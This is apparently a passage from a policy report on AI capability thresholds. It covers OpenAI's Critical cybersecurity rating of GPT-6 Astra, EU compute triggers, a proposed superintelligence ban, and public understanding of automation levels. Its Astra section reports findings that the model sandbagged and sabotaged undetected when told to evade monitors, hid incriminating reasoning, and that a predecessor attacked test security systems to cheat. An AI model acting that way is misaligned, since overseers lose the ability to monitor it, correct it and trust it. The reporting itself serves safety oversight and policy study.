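| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
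| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | No | Dropped in 2025 | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Under study | Yes |

A company with a gap in the table may still be addressing the danger in another way. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat it as a wider social and regulatory question or handle it through its rules on use. Anthropic states that it may pause development in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. This allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to, and it sets no threshold that outsiders could check a model against.

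### Astra reaches "Critical"

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets, given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this threshold.

The evidence came from tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so a second test, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), used 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two undisclosed flaws during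 the test. In the experts' assessments, it took over a computer by getting the browser to open a single file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

A browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the threshold was still some way off. It chose the more cautious reading and began to act on it before it was sure.

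| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July and August | Paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
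| September 3 | Released Astra with its strongest hacking abilities restricted |

Not all of this followed from the rating. The two-week pause was prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) links the new controls on Astra directly to the threshold. They included isolated test environments, stronger protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't.

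OpenAI also had to show that the safeguards worked. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick the model into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters are there to catch some of the requests that the model does not refuse. Another test gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, which they could cheat on by attacking the security systems around the test. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

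However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, and Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed the model to hide, and it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

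That judgment mattered more than the rating, because OpenAI could release a "Critical" Astra once it was satisfied with its own precautions. It was satisfied 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out the rating. No outside body had to agree. Constantin notes that the American government's review of new models is voluntary and expressly not a form of approval, while the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

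The trigger did slow some of the training and delay the release. Whether it made people safe enough depends on safeguards that only OpenAI could fully test.

### Computing power in EU law

The EU AI Act has a general trigger, but it is based on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than the model's intelligence. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

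A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and number of users. The company must then test the model for dangers, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

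A computing threshold has advantages as a trigger. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, so they can prepare. Two honest engineers should also get about the same number, without having to agree on what "most cognitive tasks" means.

The threshold is a weak test because training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, or let a model think for longer when it is in use, which adds nothing to its training compute. And as computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold. The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" avoids these problems because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time.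 The Commission can update the threshold to keep it consistent with that definition.

OpenAI treats the legal trigger and its own as separate. In May 2026, it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). This framework depends on computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not. A small model that turned out to be excellent at hacking could therefore be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but fall below the EU's threshold, and so not meet the legal trigger unless the Commission designated it.

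### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would attach a much heavier consequence to a general level of capability by outlawing superintelligent AI, along with systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would make the people behind today's AI criminals.

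Any list of precursors faces a version of this problem. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce, so lawmakers have to look for earlier signs. But signs that appear early enough to be useful may already be present in existing systems. For example, the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance would be a reasonable warning sign, but a law that named it would cover GPT-6 Astra.

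Supporters of a ban could answer that it is meant to cover current systems. If these systems already show warning signs, a law intended to stop development before superintelligence should apply to them, and a bill that also pauses advanced AI almost certainly covers them on purpose. This answer works only if lawmakers understand that they are voting to restrict existing products as well as a hypothetical future machine.

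Vagueness also matters more when the penalty is severe. If the EU wrongly classifies a model as a systemic risk, the company does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under a ban on precursors to superintelligence, a company whose model is misclassified has to withdraw a legal product or its staff may face prosecution. Lawmakers can therefore accept a rough measure for a duty to report, but a ban needs a definition that developers can apply before they build anything.

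In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Banning one dangerous process is easier to defend than banning a general level of capability, but the process may be just as hard to define. Anthropic has been trying to define nearly the same process for its research threshold and has revised the wording twice in 2026 alone.

### General levels and particular dangers

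The best reason to tie duties to particular dangers is that different dangers need different safeguards. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its staff knew they had to stop the model from writing attacks for criminals and from breaking out of its test environment. A model that could help make a virus would need different filters and experts. If the staff had learned only that Astra had become a Competent AGI, they would not have known which safeguards to build.

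General levels can also trigger duties for models that don't pose the risk those duties address. The imaginary system Ledger might qualify as a Competent AGI based on its accounting, translation and dispatching, while answering questions about viruses no better than a layperson. A rule that required every Competent AGI to have protections against biological weapons would impose large costs on Ledger's developer without making anyone safer.

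But a list of dangers covers only those someone thought to include. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's no longer includes persuasion. A general trigger is a useful backstop for unlisted dangers, as long as it creates a duty to look for them.

General ability may also be dangerous in itself. Late in 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their argument that even a system that shares our aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first requirement would be the ability to monitor the system.

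OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the starting point for these thresholds. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model and would combine it with other tests.

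Perplexity is a poor trigger as it stands. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. A model that treats each word as one token and has a perplexity of 16 predicts whole words as well as a model that splits each word into two tokens and has a perplexity of 4, because 4 × 4 is 16. Pachocki also accepts that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which have been some of the largest in recent years. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal text and code base.

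The requirement attached to the threshold is more promising than the measure. Astra's results support OpenAI's claim that more capable models are harder to monitor, and testers can examine monitoring directly by asking a model to hide and seeing whether they catch it. In this arrangement, a rough general measure determines which companies must run the test, and the result determines whether they may continue. The EU AI Act works in a similar way, since its computing threshold determines which companies must find out what dangers their models have but doesn't identify those dangers.

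### Who grades, and who may change the scale

Companies measure their own models against thresholds they wrote themselves, which gives them a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had reached the level in the AGI clause, whereas a company usually benefits if it finds that its models are still below a given safety level.

Astra's rating is some evidence that self-grading can work, because OpenAI gave its model the worst possible grade, Critical, and accepted a delay. It isn't conclusive, because a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, and OpenAI was about to launch this one with talk of AGI. The harder test is whether a company will find its own safeguards inadequate when a finished product is ready to sell. OpenAI has done this at least once. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company held back a later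 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Outside reviewers would make such judgments easier to trust. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case was good enough. Its own policy gives reviewers less power. It bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets them publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a release despite a strongly negative review.

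Companies can also move a threshold as their models approach it, and critics can cite several examples. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its ASL-3 security standard had to prevent, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it removed its unconditional promise to pause. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models were reaching its critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

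The companies reply that early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the company later decided that the threshold it had chosen for this ability was too low to justify them. To justify its May 2025 change, it argued that the main danger at the level in question was many people getting unguarded access to a model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the model. Some revisions make the rules stricter. OpenAI kept Astra's Critical rating while it worked on the new framework, and says the changes will extend its safeguards to cover training as well as release.

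These replies are reasonable, and a threshold that nobody could correct would be worse. But a company that was lowering its standards for profit could give the same replies, so the public needs a way to tell justified revisions from self-serving ones. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, which helps. It would help more if companies rated each new model under both the old and new wording for a year or so, so that readers could see whether a revision had changed any verdicts, and in which direction.

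The law has begun to limit this freedom. According to GovAI, company policies of this kind served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any important change within 30 days. These developers can still set their own thresholds and change them as their models approach them.

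## What levels tell the public

Most people see only a level's name or number, such as "Competent AGI" or "stage 3", and not the definition behind it. The best evidence of what they learn from these labels comes from studies that tested the levels of driving automation on drivers. Those levels date from 2014, and Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on them.

### Who watches the road

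SAE International, an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in a document called J3016. The table paraphrases the newest version, *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though the car may brake in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
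| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | The system, but a person must take over after an alert or an obvious fault |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and copes with its own failures | The system |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | The system |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, sums up Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Levels 4 and 5 as "system drives, you ride". From Level 3 upward, the manufacturer is also liable for crashes while the system is driving, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026).

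A level describes the job a system is designed to do, so a bad system can have a high level. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person who ignores the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 car that drives badly is still Level 4. The level also applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in a parking lot.

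Engineers wanted a common vocabulary because American and German agencies had each published their own scale in 2013. OEM Off-Highway's *Levels of driving automation are defined in new SAE International standard J3016* lists SAE's original aims, which included ending confusion and teaching a wider public what drivers still have to do. Regulators needed a way to specify which vehicles a rule covers. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which made J3016 a global standard in practice.

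China has gone further. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports on the country's first compulsory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. From July 2027, carmakers will have to explain a car's level, abilities and limits, and the driver's role, on their websites and on the car's screens, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. Chinese regulators apparently don't expect drivers to understand all this from the level number alone.

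### What drivers make of names and levels

Drivers usually hear a system's product name before they learn its level. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, tested five such names in a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) describes the survey. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and said what would be safe to do while using each system. All five names belonged to Level 2 systems, so the correct answers depended very little on the name.

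The drivers' answers depended a good deal on the system's name. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some people may have recognized Autopilot as Tesla's and remembered what they had heard about it, so the word itself may not explain the whole gap. Names also led people to underestimate what a system could do. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, yet no more than a third of drivers thought this was safe.

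People who regularly use these cars can be confused about them too. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The figure was higher for Super Cruise than for Autopilot this time, so names can't be the only influence. The IIHS also points to advertising, including commercials in which Cadillac drivers clap along to a song, and to differences in age and sex between the groups of owners.

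First impressions also seem to last. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, researchers briefly trained 90 people on a real Level 2 system under a made-up name. Many of the differences in people's understanding and confidence before they drove the car remained afterward, and some had grown.

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested the levels themselves in July 2018, which none of the above does. They recruited 292 drivers with an average age over 60. Each read definitions of six types of automation, either in SAE's wording or in a simpler version, and ticked which of four jobs they would still do: braking and accelerating, steering, watching the surroundings, and responding in an emergency.

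Even with the definitions in front of them, people got an average of 2.77 of the four right, compared with the 2 expected from tossing a coin for each box. They did best near the two ends of the scale and worse in the middle. They did better with the simpler wording than with SAE's for two types and worse for two, with no clear difference for the rest. Some mistakes may have been caution, since the question asked what people would do, and a nervous passenger might watch the road even when they didn't have to. Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling the public only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

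A survey can also make people look more confused than they are. Streetsblog USA's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reports a study by J.D. Power and MIT in which only 37% of drivers accurately understood what an autonomous car can do. Eleven days later the same site published a rebuttal, *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021). The researchers had asked people to choose a definition of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked the answers against SAE's supposed definition of self-driving. But SAE's J3016 lists "self-driving" as a term to avoid, so the low score may partly reflect disagreement about what the term means.

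Clearer wording can help people understand their role. In *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed videos of dashboard displays to 37 employees of Germany's road research institute, none of whom worked in automotive engineering. One group saw names like those carmakers use, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The other saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and for most systems a reminder of the driver's duties. The second group identified their role correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the first.

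Yet only 6 of the 19 people given descriptive names could put them in order of automation, and none of the 18 in the other group could. People can evidently know what to do in a car without knowing how automated it is. The researchers changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so the study can't show which helped more.

### A scale that looks like a staircase

*It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) argues that the levels of driving automation, which began as a tool for engineers, now benefit developers far more than the public. Numbering the levels suggests that automation grows steadily, that more of it is better, and that Level 5 is the natural goal. But Level 3 may be harder to engineer than Level 4, because a person who has stopped paying attention has to be ready to take over. The same level can also cover very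 different vehicles. Developers used "Level 4" both for Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and for slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport.

Recent sales support the first part of this criticism. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and expects Mercedes-Benz to make a similar change. These systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 kilometers an hour on approved German motorways. Carmakers are putting more effort into "Level 2+", an unofficial name for systems that do more of the driving but leave the driver responsible, and many buyers get more use from these than from Level 3.

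Drivers can't even tell from a car's automation level whether they may take their hands off the wheel. Chinese rules forbid hands-free driving at Level 3, while American drivers can do it at Level 2.

SAE has tried several times to correct the impression that its levels are steps to be climbed in order. Its original aims included describing "a step-wise progression through the levels". In 2018 it added that the levels are categories and don't represent merit, technical sophistication or the order in which products will appear. It then released a simpler chart for consumers, according to SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). In September 2026 it replaced short names such as "Conditional Driving Automation" with descriptions of what the person has to do.

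The new descriptions should help, since they resemble the reminders that Czupi and Shi tested, but SAE kept the numbers. In August 2026, Božović was still asking, in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, what it would take to reach Level 5. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that he wasn't sure anyone would ever reach it.

The levels may still work for engineers, their original audience, even if they are unsuitable for advertising. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report, credits them with giving engineers common terms while the technology was developing. Bryan Reimer of MIT, who worked on the 2018 survey of the levels, told WardsAuto that they were "created by engineers for engineers".

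### What people take "AGI" to mean

Many people don't know what "AGI" stands for. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI research conference. Only 63% knew. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". Even if these people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Knowing what the letters stand for is also much easier than knowing what the term means.

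*AGI* is also an older abbreviation for adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns. Dictionary.com's entry for *AGI* quotes two newspaper examples from consecutive days in April 2026, one about human-level AI and the other about adjusted gross income.

Pollsters can avoid the problem by supplying a definition, but then they learn only what people think of AGI as they defined it. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed nearly 500 American adults in 2021 and a similar number in 2023. They described AGI as a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Agreement that such a system is possible grew between the surveys. Respondents agreed less strongly that anyone should build one than that it is possible, and they mostly disagreed that it should have human rights.

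nablatheta also paid a polling company to ask Americans about superhuman AI. In mid-2025, 25% thought it would ever be possible, and in a later poll 35% did. These figures can't be combined with Jones and Skiena's into a trend in belief about "AGI", because matching people and surpassing them are different achievements.

The same blogger's polls hint that wording may affect people's answers. Asked about building superintelligent AI, 6% of people called it a good idea and 75% a bad one. Asked about AI that repeatedly improves itself, 12% called it good and 69% bad. Wording might explain the difference, but the two questions also describe different things, and the blogger doesn't name the pollster or give the sample sizes. To find out whether "superintelligence" sounds more alarming than "AGI", researchers would have to use both words for the same system.

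People also misunderstand how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a poll in which only 27% of regular AI users correctly described how a chatbot produces its answers, while 44% thought it looked them up in a database. Only 51% of the public knew that AI can make things up. Someone who thinks a chatbot uses a database might take the level "Expert" to mean that every entry is accurate.

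News reports don't necessarily explain what a system at a given level can do. Axios's headline about OpenAI's five stages announced that the company was nearing AI capable of reasoning. Someone who read only that headline would learn that OpenAI was about to move up a stage, but not which problems its next system could solve.

### An experiment that would settle more

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a set of AGI levels on the public in the way Seppelt and colleagues tested the driving levels. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose a real AI system and measure how often it succeeds at 20 everyday tasks, such as summarizing a lease or working out a tax refund. They would then divide participants at random into four groups and tell each group something different:

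- only that it is an AI system
- that it is a "Competent AGI"
- that it is a "Competent AGI", with DeepMind's definition
- a few things it does well and a few it does badly, none of them among the 20 tasks

Every participant would estimate how often the system succeeds at each task and say which results they would check before relying on them. If the system gets 90% of tax refunds right and a participant guesses 60%, the error is 30 percentage points. If people who saw the level made errors as large as those made by people who saw only "an AI system", the level gave them no useful information. A comparison with the fourth group would show whether a few plain examples work better than the level.

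Asking about success rates avoids the flaw in the J.D. Power survey, which is that AGI has no official definition to grade people's answers against. A question about how often a particular system gets tax refunds right has a correct answer.

The groups would have to be much larger than Czupi and Shi's. Suppose half of the people who saw only "an AI system" would check its tax calculation, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another group. They would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,560 in all.

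A second experiment could give everyone the same description of a system but randomly label it "advanced AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence" for each person. Researchers would then ask how worried people are and whether they support measures such as compulsory safety tests. This experiment should be separate from the first, because a label can change how worried people are without improving their understanding of what a system can do.

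### How far the comparison with cars goes

Some of the findings about cars probably apply to AI. An impressive name can make people trust a product too much, and they may continue to do so even after using it. A single number can hide large differences between systems, as it did with the minivans and the shuttles. People may also read a numbered scale as a forecast, even if the paper that introduces it says it isn't one.

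Driving levels divide duties between a person and a machine, while most AGI levels rank ability. A driver who understands Level 2 knows to watch the road, but a bookkeeper who understands that a system is "Competent AGI" knows how it compares with skilled adults and still has to decide whether to check its work. DeepMind's separate levels of autonomy are closer to the driving levels because they describe who does what.

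Ranks may be easier to understand than duties, so the public could understand AGI levels better than it has understood the driving levels. "Better than half of skilled adults" is a simpler idea than a car that drives itself until it signals the driver to take over. The more likely problem is that readers will understand the rank but wrongly assume that the system is about equally good at everything.

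The two kinds of level also need different evidence. A driving system's level follows from the job its carmaker designed it to do. An AI model's level depends on how well it performs, whatever its company intended, so someone has to compare it with people on a wide range of tasks before calling it Competent.

The top levels also differ. A Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a person could, but a Level 5 AGI outperforms every human, so someone who knew only the driving scale would badly underestimate what Level 5 means for AGI.

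An AI product could borrow the useful part of the driving levels by telling people what they have to do. Germany's road research institute already reduces the six levels to three roles: a driver, a user who must be ready to take over, and a passenger. The equivalent instructions for office software might be "check everything", "answer when it asks for help" and "no need to check". Each instruction would have to apply to a task, as SAE's levels apply to the feature in use. For example, the imaginary system Ledger might need no checking when it dispatches trucks, but a person should still check every refund it records for the client with the odd rules.
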